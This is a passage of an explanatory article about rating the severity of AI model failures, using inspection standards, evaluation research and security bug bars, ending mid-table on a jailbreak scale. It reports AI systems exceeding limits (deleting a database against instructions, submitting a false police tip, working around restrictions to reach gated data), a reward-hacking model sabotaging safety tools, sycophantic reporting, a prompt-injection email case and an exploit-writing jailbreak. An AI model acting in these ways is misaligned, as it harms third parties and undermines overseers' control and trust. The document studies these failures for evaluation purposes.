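# Separating superficial from consequential failures when grading AI models

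## What do "critical", "major" and "minor" mean when a model is graded?

AI models fail in many ways, from an awkward tone to advice that could injure someone. The severity of a failure is how much harm or loss it causes, or would cause if somebody used the output. Testers usually sort failures by severity into a few named levels, which many schemes call critical, major and minor.

A hypothetical example shows why testers need these levels. A parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 20 kilograms. A usual single dose is about 15 milligrams per kilogram, or roughly 300 milligrams for this child. The chatbot opens with "Salutations, esteemed guardian!", numbers its four steps 1, 2, 4 and 5, and gives the dose as 3,000 milligrams.

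Correcting the greeting would not change what the parent does, and neither would correcting the numbering, since no step refers to another by its number. Correcting the dose would cut the amount of the drug the child swallows to a tenth. A flaw is superficial if correcting it would change no decision, action or outcome for the people affected, and consequential if leaving it in would make one of those worse.

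Now suppose two other chatbots answer the same question, and a tester simply counts flaws.

| Answer | Odd greeting | Misnumbered list | Tenfold dose | Flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| C | no | no | yes | 1 |

By number of flaws, C is the best of the three answers, but it could poison the child. B is the only one a parent could safely follow. A developer who fixed A's greeting and list could also report two-thirds fewer flaws without making the child any safer. Marking each answer pass or fail does not help much either, because all three fail and B looks as bad as C. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same complaint about tests of AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as databases and file systems. It argues that an accuracy figure cannot distinguish a harmless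 formatting error from the deletion of files. In one incident it cites, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

### From tester to decision

An evaluation is a test in which someone collects a model's outputs or actions and grades them. The grader may be a person, a program such as a suite of software tests, or an AI judge, which is a language model instructed to grade another model's output. Multiple-choice questions need little more than an answer key. For open-ended tasks, where many responses could be right, graders often use a rubric, a written list of criteria.

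*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes four forms that an AI judge's verdict can take: a score, a yes or no, a choice between two answers, and a selection from several options. None of these conveys severity unless the person writing the instructions asks for it, and a single score can hide it. One prompt the survey reproduces has the judge consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, then give one overall number from 1 to 10. The judge has to weigh a tenfold dosing error against a pleasing level of detail, and nobody can tell from the number how it did so.

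Automation also affects which flaws a test picks up. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that automating grading can draw evaluators towards whatever a machine scores easily and away from what they set out to measure. For example, a few lines of code can catch the jump from 2 to 4 in a numbered list, but catching the wrong dose takes a reference value and the child's weight. The guide advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample, and to measure each component of a multi-part skill separately.

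Red-teaming is a different activity, in which people deliberately try to make a model or AI product fail in order to find its weaknesses. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, compared six exercises on models from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and found that they differed in their purpose, who was on the team and what the organisers published. Some teams of crowdworkers, short of time, kept attacking areas where harmful output was easy to produce and left harder ones alone. A long list of failures in one area may therefore mean only that the area was easy to attack.

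A finding is one failure or weakness that a test or red team reports. The tester writes down the prompt, the output and what went wrong, and the tester or a reviewer assigns a severity. Someone with authority over the product then decides whether to release it anyway, fix the problem first, or ignore the finding. After a fix, testers should run the case again. The severity label matters most when the finding reaches the person deciding, who has probably not read every output and relies on the label to know which ones to read.

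How well this works in AI companies is hard to judge from outside. Feffer and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting red-team results, and the organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of their six cases. Feffer and colleagues propose questions that every exercise should answer, including what level of risk is acceptable, who will see the reports, who is responsible for fixing the problems and how to tell whether the fixes worked. If those questions go unanswered, a severity label does not commit anyone to act.

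### Three classes from the inspection line

The three labels are much older than language models. They appear in the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), better known as MIL-STD-105D, which the American armed services had to use when they inspected goods by sampling. In this method, called acceptance sampling, an inspector who receives ten thousand fuses tests a random sample from the batch, or "lot", counts the defects, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on that count.

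This standard defines a defect as any departure from the specified requirements. Its classes sort defects by their likely effects once the product is in use. The right-hand column below applies these classes to the chatbot.

| Class | Meaning in the 1963 standard | Equivalent in the paracetamol answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Likely to endanger people who use, maintain or depend on the product, or to stop a major item such as a ship or aircraft from doing its job | The tenfold dose |
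| Major | Not critical, but likely to cause failure or to make the product materially less usable for its purpose | Dosing advice for adults only, so that the parent has to look elsewhere |
| Minor | Unlikely to make the product materially less usable, or a departure from standards with little bearing on its use | The odd greeting; the misnumbered list |

These definitions don't depend on how large a defect is or how bad it looks, and they don't require that anyone has been hurt. The standard bases the critical class on what "judgment and experience" indicate, so it openly relies on people who know the product to decide. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), a later revision, kept all three definitions almost word for word. Translation assessors and software vendors have since built their own scales with similar labels, some with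 numerical weights.

The classes had a practical use: a buyer could tolerate a different rate of defects in each. The standard's term for a tolerated rate is the acceptable quality level, or AQL, the highest average number of defects per hundred units that the buyer regards as satisfactory. The 1963 text allowed separate AQLs for separate groups of defects and left the numbers to the contract. For actual numbers it is easier to look at tinned food. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards for Condition of Food Containers*, in force in 2026, has these default limits, in defects per hundred containers:

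| Class of defect | Before shipment to the buyer | At later inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Major | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| All classes together | 6.5 | 10.0 |

A lot has to meet all three limits, and a good result on one earns no slack on another. Suppose a tester borrowed the first column for two chatbots and sampled 200 answers from each. The first chatbot produces 12 odd greetings and nothing worse, or 6 flaws per hundred answers. The second produces two tenfold doses, or 1 per hundred. A plain count favours the second chatbot six to one. Against the limits, the first chatbot falls just inside the total of 6.5, while the second has four times the tolerated rate of critical defects. (Real inspectors compare their counts with tables of acceptance numbers, set so that a lot exactly at the limit passes about 95 percent of the time.)

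The international standard, ISO 2859-1, takes the same approach. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) uses letters instead of the old words. Class A, the type of highest concern, gets a very small AQL, class B a larger one, and so on. Inspectors generally draw one sample for all the classes and apply a different acceptance number to each. For the most serious types of failure, both the American and the international standard also let the buyer have every unit checked and refuse the lot as soon as one critical defect turns up. The current edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), keeps a clause for this "special reservation".

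Even in industry, these terms were never quite uniform. In the Code of Federal Regulations, a "critical" flaw in a food can is one that seriously affects the container's usability, with no mention of injury, and a "minor" flaw is one that materially affects its appearance. The code also has a fourth class, "insignificant", for flaws that affect neither appearance nor use to any real degree, which inspectors must not record. "Critical" therefore means something different for a can than for a missile, and readers of an AI report likewise need the report's definition to know what the word means there.

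Another rule from can inspection carries over well to AI: when defects have a common cause, the inspector scores only the most serious one. If a can leaks and the leak has rusted the outside, the inspector records the leak, which is critical, and not the pitted rust, which is major. Likewise, a model that misreads a child's weight and then repeats the wrong dose in a table and a closing summary has made one critical error. Counting three errors would exaggerate the failure, and counting only the table's untidy formatting would miss it.

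The other is ISO's distinction between a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a specified requirement, and a defect, which is a failure to meet the needs of intended use. A product can have one without the other, because a specification may be stricter or laxer than what the customer needs. An AI rubric is also a specification. If it has a criterion for cheerful greetings but none for doses, answer C gets full marks.

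The analogy has limits. Factory defect rates are meaningful because inspectors sample at random from goods made under similar conditions. Red-teamers choose prompts that they expect to cause trouble, so their findings cannot support a figure such as "two critical failures per hundred answers". An evaluation can support such a figure if its prompts resemble what users ask. Scale is also a problem, because even the lowest tolerated rate that the 1989 revision covers, 0.01 percent, would mean a hundred critical failures a month for a chatbot that handles a million medical questions in that time. The revision also rules out its use where producers can get defects down to a few per million.

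### Severity is not frequency, visibility, effort or priority

Much confusion in grading comes from letting some other property of a failure stand in for its severity. Frequency is the likeliest candidate, since a tester who sees the same flaw forty times in an afternoon will tend to think it important. Rabanser and colleagues keep the two apart with separate measures. Compliance, *S*comp, is the share of tasks in which an agent breaks none of a set of constraints, such as a ban on destructive operations. Harm severity, *S*harm, covers only the tasks with a violation. Each of those tasks takes the weight of its worst violation (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium, 1 for high), and *S*harm is 1 minus the average weight, so a higher figure means milder violations. Their safety score then combines the two:

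safety = 1 − (1 − *S*comp) × (1 − *S*harm)

An agent that opens a file it should not have opened in 4 percent of tasks, a low-severity violation, scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent that wipes a customer database in 1 percent of tasks, a high-severity violation, also scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Few companies would regard the two as interchangeable, so it is worth checking frequency and severity before the combined score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average because, they argue, averaging hides rare catastrophes. In aviation, the tolerated frequency of an error depends on its severity. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

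The visibility of an error can also mislead graders about its severity. Suppose a model summarises a lease clearly but omits the clause that lets the landlord end it at a month's notice. The tenant can't tell from the summary that anything is missing. Broken table borders in the same summary would be obvious but harmless. Visibility can affect whether harm follows. If the chatbot had recommended 300,000 milligrams of paracetamol, most parents would have stopped and checked. But severity concerns what happens if someone acts on the output, so graders should note separately how likely someone is to catch the error first.

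The severity of a failure is separate from how hard it is to fix. A health chatbot might give out the wrong number for the poisons helpline because of one mistyped digit in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer supplies. The fix takes a minute, but until someone makes it, people who call that number in an emergency won't reach the helpline. The same chatbot's habit of opening every reply with "Great question!" harms nobody, but removing it could take a round of retraining.

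Priority, the order in which a team will deal with its findings, is the easiest of the four to confuse with severity, because severity helps determine it, along with deadlines, publicity and the number of people exposed. If a chatbot misspells its owner's name on the morning of a launch, somebody will fix it within the hour, but the failure is still minor. Dangerous drug advice from an unreleased feature is a critical failure even if the company has switched the feature off until spring and the repair can reasonably wait. Under the ISO standard, inspectors classify what they find, and a "responsible authority" separately decides whether to scrap, sort, rework or hold a rejected lot. If a team marks the drug-advice failure down to minor because nobody needs to fix it this month, whoever switches the feature on in spring will have no warning.

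## When is a visible flaw harmless, and when does it matter?

A tester can check whether a flaw is superficial by correcting only that flaw and asking whether anyone affected would then decide or act differently, or end up better off. If not, the flaw is superficial.

Before running this counterfactual test on a real output, the tester has to know who will act on the output and what they will use it for. The correction should also be as small as possible. A tester who rewrites a rude sentence from scratch may make it clearer as well as politer, and then can't tell which change made the difference.

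Correcting one flaw at a time to see whether the outcome changes can mislead a tester when either of two errors is enough to cause the harm. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a tenant that she has missed the deadline for a rent rebate and that her landlord is exempt from the scheme. Either claim would stop her from applying. If the tester corrects only one, she still doesn't apply, so both errors look superficial. Correcting them together as well as separately avoids this mistake.

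### Sarcasm, formatting and confidence

A customer asks a shop's chatbot how long he has to return a kettle. The chatbot mocks him for reading only half of his receipt, then correctly tells him he has 30 days. He would return the kettle just the same without the mockery. But it might annoy him, and annoyance is technically an outcome, so the test needs a threshold below which a difference doesn't count. Setting that threshold is a matter of judgement, and testers should record the one they chose.

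Now suppose somebody writes at two in the morning that they can't cope, and asks whether it is worth ringing a helpline. The chatbot makes a similar sarcastic remark, then gives the right number. The remark might lead someone who would otherwise have rung to close the chat instead. The tester can't know what any one person would do, but a realistic chance that someone in danger gives up on help is enough to make the sarcasm consequential.

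The harm from a formatting error also depends on who or what reads the output. A missing bracket is a blemish in a chat window, but it can stop an order that a pharmacy's software has to read. The software then reports an error and somebody sends the order again. An error that the software doesn't detect could do more damage. If the model writes one and a half kilograms as "1,500", with the decimal comma usual in Germany, software set up for British numbers will read it as fifteen hundred and report no error. A German customer would understand the same figure in a chat.

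A confident tone attached to a false claim is the hardest of these cases. Suppose a chatbot insists there is no doubt that a tax form is due on 30 April, when it is due on 31 January. If the tester corrects the date but keeps the tone, the user files on time. If the tester keeps the wrong date but changes the tone to "I think so, but please check", some users will check and also file on time. Both flaws are consequential, because the wrong date causes the late filing and the confident tone makes users less likely to catch the error. The same tone would be superficial if the date were right, but a rubric that always counts overconfidence as minor will misgrade answers like this one.

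### How easily a reader can catch the error

Research on text recognition offers a way to grade how easily readers can catch an error. Text-recognition programs turn images of pages into text, and testers usually score them by character error rate (CER), the number of single-character edits needed to correct the output divided by the length of the correct text. In *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, Nguyen and Zang (2026) object that CER counts a typo as heavily as a wrong name. One program reads "strategically" as "strategicallv", and another reads the agency acronym AGFD as ACFD. Readers can easily correct the typo, but they have no way to notice that the acronym now refers to a different organization.

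Their alternative, semCER, keeps the list of edits and the length *m* of the correct text, but gives each edit a severity *s* between 0 and 1 where CER charges 1:

semCER = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*q) / *m*

An AI judge assigns the severities. It receives both texts with one edit marked and rates how much that edit prevents a reader from noticing and repairing it. The examples below come from the judge's instructions.

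| Level | Severity | What the reader can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nothing needs repair | "3pm" becomes "3pM" |
| 1 | 0.25 | Sees a non-word and knows what it should be | "improving" becomes "imbroving" |
| 2 | 0.5 | May notice that a real word is out of place | "turn left" becomes "turn lift" |
| 3 | 0.75 | Sees that something is wrong but can't restore it | "13th floor" becomes "23th floor" |
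| 4 | 1 | Has no sign that anything is wrong | A meeting at 3pm becomes one at 8pm |

An edit's severity is the average of the values assigned to each level, weighted by the probability the judge gives that level. If the judge puts 60 percent on level 3 and 40 percent on level 4, the severity is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.85. In one line of 35 characters, six edits gave a CER of 0.171. Their severities added up to 1.90, mostly from a single wrong word, and dividing that by 35 gives a semCER of 0.054.

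On this scale "imbroving", which looks dreadful, costs a quarter as much as "8pm", which looks perfect.

To check the scale, Nguyen and Zang had native or fluent readers rate about 85 single errors in each of three languages, without seeing the judge's ratings. The rank correlation between judge and readers, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.81 in English, 0.66 in Vietnamese and 0.82 in Chinese. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the sample deliberately spanned mild, middling and severe errors, which are easy to tell apart. Within those severity bands, the correlations fell to 0.30 in English, 0.33 in Vietnamese and 0.52 in Chinese.

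The ranking is still useful to someone with time to check only a tenth of the errors. When errors were sorted by the judge's severity, the top tenth accounted for 81 to 92 percent as much damage as the readers' own top tenth. When they were sorted by the penalty CER assigns, the figure was 29 to 55 percent.

Readers also chose between pairs of transcriptions that CER and semCER had ranked in opposite order. In this test, Nguyen and Zang compared semCER with normalised CER, which ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation.

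| Readers' majority agreed with | English | Vietnamese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| semCER | 71% | 79% | 78% |
| Normalised CER | 58% | 80% | 60% |

So semCER had no advantage in Vietnamese. Normalised CER tracked readers' judgments of whole transcriptions at least as well as semCER in all three languages, and Nguyen and Zang recommend keeping it for scoring them. Much of the gain comes from removing cosmetic differences before counting errors, and the judge is useful mainly for showing which of the remaining errors to look at first.

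The readers had studied worked examples and rated on the same five levels as the judge. Nguyen and Zang acknowledge that this tests whether the judge applies the scale as people do, but not whether recoverability is the right thing to measure. They did not test what happens when people or programs use the faulty text.

Recoverability is also not quite the same as severity. A wrong birth year gets the full penalty of 1, as an undetectable wrong digit in a prescription would, though in many documents nobody would act on the birth year. The scale is better read as a measure of how likely an error is to get past an attentive reader, and the tester still has to judge the consequences if it does.

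Errors may be harder to see in the output of more fluent systems. Nguyen and Zang counted how often a wrong letter happened to produce another real word. In printed German, this was true of 30 percent of the letter errors made by general-purpose models that read images, compared with 4 percent for older recognition programs and 3 percent for random letter errors of the same shape. An older program might write "bv" for "by", which a spellchecker would flag, while a fluent model might write "has" for "had". Graders who look for visible damage will find less of it in the fluent model's output, even if it makes as many errors.

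### A shifted claim and a shifted tone

Tone and content can also vary independently when a model reports on data. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) studied a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to adjust their answers to what a user seems to want. They gave a model summaries of statistical results and varied the request. One version was neutral, one asked for honesty, one demanded brutal criticism, and one asked for the strongest case that the findings mattered. None told the model to state anything false.

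The summaries described four situations: a real effect, a confounded result (an apparent effect that failed a robustness check), a well-supported finding of no effect, and a study too small to tell. Each combination ran 30 times, making 480 reports. An AI judge compared every report with the correct interpretation. It could flag a factual shift, where the report's conclusion about the data was wrong, or a "tone-only" shift, where the conclusion was essentially right but the language was rosier or gloomier than a neutral restatement.

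The table gives the share of reports with each flag, factual shift first.

| What the data showed | Neutral | Honest | Brutally critical | Seeking significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% | 97% / 100% | 3% / 47% |
| Confounded result | 0% / 7% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 83% | 0% / 13% |
| Well-supported null | 0% / 0% | 0% / 7% | 7% / 100% | 0% / 90% |
| Study too small to tell | 3% / 3% | 13% / 7% | 70% / 100% | 100% / 97% |

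Tone shifted far more often than content, with 199 of the 480 reports flagged for tone and 88 for factual shifts. Two combinations, the ones at 97 and 100 percent in the table, account for 59 of the 88 factual shifts, and brutal criticism of the small study accounts for another 21. Balani and Panda slightly overstate the pattern when they trace nearly all of the factual shifts to the first two.

The judge also applied the "tone-only" label more loosely than its definition allows. The label is meant for reports with a sound conclusion, but the judge gave it to all 30 brutally critical reports on the real effect, 29 of which it had also marked as factually wrong. The tone-only figures are therefore better read as the share of reports whose tone shifted, whether or not the claim also changed. Tone shifted alone most clearly for the confounded result under brutal criticism (25 of 30 reports,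 none with a factual shift) and for the well-supported null when the user wanted significance (27 of 30, again none).

Some of the factual shifts could be mistaken for differences in wording. When the user wanted significance from the small study, most reports properly declined to claim an effect. But they called the result a clean or credible null, even though the study could have missed a real effect. Correcting that phrase matters because a researcher who was about to drop the question might run a larger study instead.

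It is harder to say whether the changes of tone were superficial. A gloomy write-up of a sound result may not sway a researcher who knows the numbers, but it may sway a funder who reads only the summary. Balani and Panda did not ask any readers to make a decision, so their rates can't answer the question. In the brutal condition, the user had also asked for unsoftened criticism, so part of the harsh tone came from the model following instructions. Balani and Panda name neither the model nor the judge, so it is also hard to know which systems the percentages apply to.

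### Harm that happened and harm that could have

Sometimes a model does something plainly wrong and nobody acts on it. On 18 July 2026, an automated test required Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a police tip form on a page about an unsolved homicide. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

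The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) came out two days after that call. It covers several kinds of behaviour, including the submission of sensitive forms on real websites, and describes the cases found so far as having had "minimal real-world impact". The police called the delay in detecting and reporting one of those cases, the tip, "unacceptable". Both statements can be true, because Anthropic was describing the consequences of the cases as a group rather than how quickly it noticed and reported each one.

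The tip ended up as spam, so deleting it would change nothing in the murder investigation. The failure would be superficial if severity covered only actual harm, but it covers potential harm too. The model did nothing to keep the tip from investigators, and if the tip had gone through, a detective might have spent hours on a sighting that never took place. A tester should therefore rate the tip as if it had reached an investigator, and record separately that it didn't.

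When judging potential harm, it seems more sensible to assume that events take their usual course after the output arrives than to imagine the worst case. A tester who always imagines the worst will call every error critical, because any error could conceivably lead to a death. A vague tip would probably have wasted some of an investigator's time, and only an unlikely chain of events would have led from it to the wrong person going to prison.

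The delay should be a separate finding, because it was a failure of the company's monitoring, not the model's output. A timely warning would have changed little this time, but it could have saved the police eleven weeks if they had been following up the tip. Anthropic's response went well beyond the actual damage. Bot Mutiny reports that the company switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

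### When a trivial flaw is a symptom

An obvious objection to the counterfactual test is that it misses warning signs. For example, the steps in the paracetamol answer are numbered 1, 2, 4 and 5. The model may have miscounted, or it may have dropped a step 3 that told the parent not to give any other medicine containing paracetamol.

Renumbering the list doesn't restore the missing warning, so the test correctly classifies the numbering error as superficial and the omission as consequential. But a superficial flaw can still be worth investigating, because the gap in the numbers may be the only reason anyone would look for a missing step.

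Testers can check whether a visible flaw is a symptom of a more serious one. Suppose 10 of 100 answers with numbering gaps lack a safety step, compared with 1 of 100 properly numbered answers. A numbering gap is then a good reason to read an answer more closely. If the rates are equal, a gap is no evidence of a missing step. Either way, testers should not rate the numbering error itself as critical, because the missing step needs a separate entry and fix.

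A visible flaw matters more when it might reveal a habit. Anthropic's October report lists Claude using link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool, which sounds harmless. It also lists Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. According to Fortune, Anthropic describes most of the reported behaviours as "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle when it should stop. If the two behaviours have a common cause, a team that dismisses the shortened links as trivial misses an easy warning of the more serious problem.

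Anthropic's assessment of some more serious cybersecurity incidents, published in September, considers signs of what a model might do next as well as the damage done. Anthropic notes that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions or coordinate with other agents. However, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited one transcript to include stronger signs that it was not in a simulation. These observations are relevant to the model's future behavior, even though they don't change the damage the original incident caused.

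Training provides some evidence too. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a paper that Anthropic published in November 2025 about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. An experimental model trained on coding tasks began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. Cheating on a coding exercise hurts no one directly, so a grader could easily have treated it as harmless. But the finding covers only one experimental model and one kind of cheating, so it gives no reason to see a broken table or a sarcastic aside as the first sign of sabotage.

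### Harmless to whom?

The severity of a flaw seems to depend on who is affected, so no flaw is minor in itself. A broken table of medicine doses is a nuisance to a sighted reader, who can see which figure belongs where. But a blind parent whose screen reader reads the cells aloud in order may hear the adult dose straight after the word "child" and give the child too much.

How much a flaw matters also depends on the language. In Nguyen and Zang's study, the judge's average penalty for a wrong accent or similar mark was 0.06 in Spanish and 0.75 in Telugu, where the marks carry much more of the meaning. No readers checked the ratings in either language. The same error can also vary in severity within one language. In one Vietnamese line, a single changed mark turned "being" into "worthy", but readers could work out the intended word from the sentence. In another, the same change turned the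 name of a folk-tale heroine, Tấm, into Tám, a different name, and readers could not work out the original.

Two testers who have different users in mind can disagree about severity without either being wrong, so a severity label should say which users it applies to. This is easy for a tool that only hospital nurses use. For a general chatbot, a reasonable rule is to rate the flaw for the most vulnerable group that can be expected to rely on the answer, and to record the size of that group separately. Averaging harm across all users would be worse, because an error that would poison one reader in a thousand and be ignored by the rest would look negligible. Rating every flaw for the most vulnerable reader imaginable would make almost everything critical, and the labels would no longer help anyone choose what to fix.

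A flaw can affect people who never used the model. Neither the Philadelphia police nor the victim's family had asked Claude for anything. Untidy code that works raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because the person who requested it may never notice, but the programmer who later has to change it will.

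## How do security and red-team programs rate a finding?

Software companies and the outside researchers who report security flaws to them often disagree about how serious a flaw is. The researcher may want a reward and a quick fix, while the company may have hundreds of other reports waiting. The company can help both sides by publishing its rules for rating flaws in advance. People who rate the failures of AI models have borrowed two kinds of rules from software security, the bug bar and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.

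A bug bar is a table that gives a severity level for each type of flaw. Whoever handles a new report finds the row that fits and reads off the level, so most of the debate about severity happens when the company writes the table. Microsoft has long used one for ordinary software. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to it for machine learning, which describes nine threats, such as an attacker corrupting the data a model learns from. The supplement covers only deliberate attacks, although the taxonomy it draws on also includes accidental failures.

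The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10. An assessor answers set questions about the flaw, such as whether the attacker needs a password, and a formula turns the answers into a score. In version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet easily take full control of a program, with no password and no help from the victim, scores 9.8 (Critical). If the victim has to click on something first, the score falls to 8.8 (High).

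### Microsoft's classification for AI systems

Microsoft extended its bug bar to AI products in 2023 and has revised it since. One of its main entries is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends an email containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant shows the user a malicious link. The damage depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware.

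Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click at least once, Microsoft rates it as Important, one level lower.

Suppose a scammer sends the email to a thousand people. If the assistant forwards their files by itself, all thousand lose them. If it only shows a link and 5 percent click, 50 people lose their files. Those 50 are harmed as much as if the assistant had forwarded the files itself, so requiring a click changes the likelihood of the harm but not its severity. The label therefore mixes likelihood with severity. If a new version of the assistant starts opening links on its own, an Important flaw becomes a Critical one without any change in the injection.

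Microsoft screens out many findings that look worse than they are before it assigns a severity level. Its 2023 announcement, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, says that getting irrelevant text into a prompt is a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes the model's behaviour. A wrong answer qualifies only if someone can cause such answers consistently by altering valid inputs, with a demonstrable effect on security. A finding is out of scope if only the attacker sees the manipulated answer, as when a researcher gets a shopping assistant to insult its own maker in the researcher's own chat. Microsoft still encourages people to report such cases to the product team as ordinary bugs.

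When an attack extracts information through a model's answers, its severity depends on how sensitive the information is. The table shows the levels Microsoft assigns.

| What the attacker can do | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Work out a sensitive detail of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
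| Reconstruct a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Work out a sensitive property of the whole training set | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Copy the model itself | Critical | Important | Low |
| Recover another user's input | Important | Low | Low |

Within a row, the same technique can be rated Important or Low depending on the data. This is close to the principle that severity depends on what happens to the people affected. A researcher might use the same method to reconstruct a page of a published novel or a medical record, but only the medical record exposes a patient.

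Reading down a column works less well, because the technique can be a poor guide to the damage. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV. Anyone who can tell that a neighbour's record was in the training data then knows that the neighbour has HIV. The technique belongs in the first row, which is rated Moderate, but the effect is to disclose a sensitive detail, which belongs in the second row and is rated Important. Microsoft describes its levels as guidelines, so the person handling the report has some room to choose the row that fits the effect.

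The 2023 announcement included system prompt extraction among the new types of vulnerability, but the current classification explicitly excludes it. Anthropic takes the same view and publishes its own system prompts. A leaked system prompt looks dramatic because it exposes instructions that users don't normally see, but in most cases nobody can use it to do harm. If the prompt contains a password, the problem is that the developer stored it there, and the developer should move it.

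### Harmful content has no severity level

Microsoft handles harmful content separately from security. It lists eleven categories of harmful content, including hate speech, offensive language, election misinformation and help with chemical or biological weapons. The company decides only whether a reported output is in scope for investigation, and doesn't rate its severity. It considers how deep the model's answer went, whether the information was available elsewhere and what kind of interaction the user had with the model.

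Under Microsoft's published classification, a chatbot that swears at a customer and one that helps somebody make a nerve agent could both be labeled "in scope". Microsoft's investigators presumably treat them differently, but a researcher can't learn from the classification which case would get attention first, nor can a product manager learn which one should hold up a release.

Anyone who weighs the depth of an answer against the availability of the information is already estimating how much harm it could do. Reducing that estimate to a yes or no discards most of it, and someone who has to rank fifty in-scope reports will need to make it again. There is some reason to wait before rating content, since the harm from a passage depends heavily on who reads it and a premature scale could make guesses look precise. Microsoft calls this an emerging area in which it is still forming its standards.

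The categories also fit unintentional errors poorly, so a mistake that could poison a child is harder to classify than a swear word. The tenfold paracetamol dose isn't a security vulnerability, because nobody attacked anything. It also falls outside the category for false information, which Microsoft limits to content created with intent to deceive. On a generous reading, it might fit the self-harm category, which includes encouraging behaviour that may lead to physical injury. Microsoft says that the list is not exhaustive.

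The company's red team has a broader idea of failure. By October 2024, Bullwinkel and colleagues had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. They record the system under test, the person they are imitating, the methods they used, the weakness and its impact. They imitate both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, so the paracetamol case would fit.

Red-team programs advise testers to begin with the possible impacts and work backwards to the ways someone could cause them. This requires knowing what the system can do and where people will use it. One customer might use a language model to write stories while another uses the same model to summarise patient records, and a failure that merely spoils a story could mislead a doctor. A bug bar, which lists flaws by type, can't easily account for these differences because it doesn't describe the businesses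 that will buy the product.

### A dispute over one jailbreak

Anthropic's severity scale followed a public dispute over the seriousness of one jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the Resilient Cyber newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, researchers at Amazon had reportedly got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access worldwide.

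Within days of the suspension, roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse it, Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*. They argued that it deprived the people who defend computer systems of a defensive tool, while the Chinese company Zhipu AI supplied its own model in its place.

By 1 July the government had lifted the controls and the models were back. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure measures how well the repair works, but the dispute was over how much damage the jailbreak could have done without it.

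Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had given attackers very little. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that in the company's tests, several less capable models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the same demonstrations. According to the newsletter, the government was concerned that a leading model could be made to produce offensive capabilities at all. The government focused on what the model had done and Anthropic on what it had added to tools people already had, so they could agree on every fact about the jailbreak and still rate it very differently.

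Anthropic concluded that the industry had no consistent way to assess jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a shared scale.

### How the jailbreak scale works

Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) in July 2026. It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and assessors score them on four axes.

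| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
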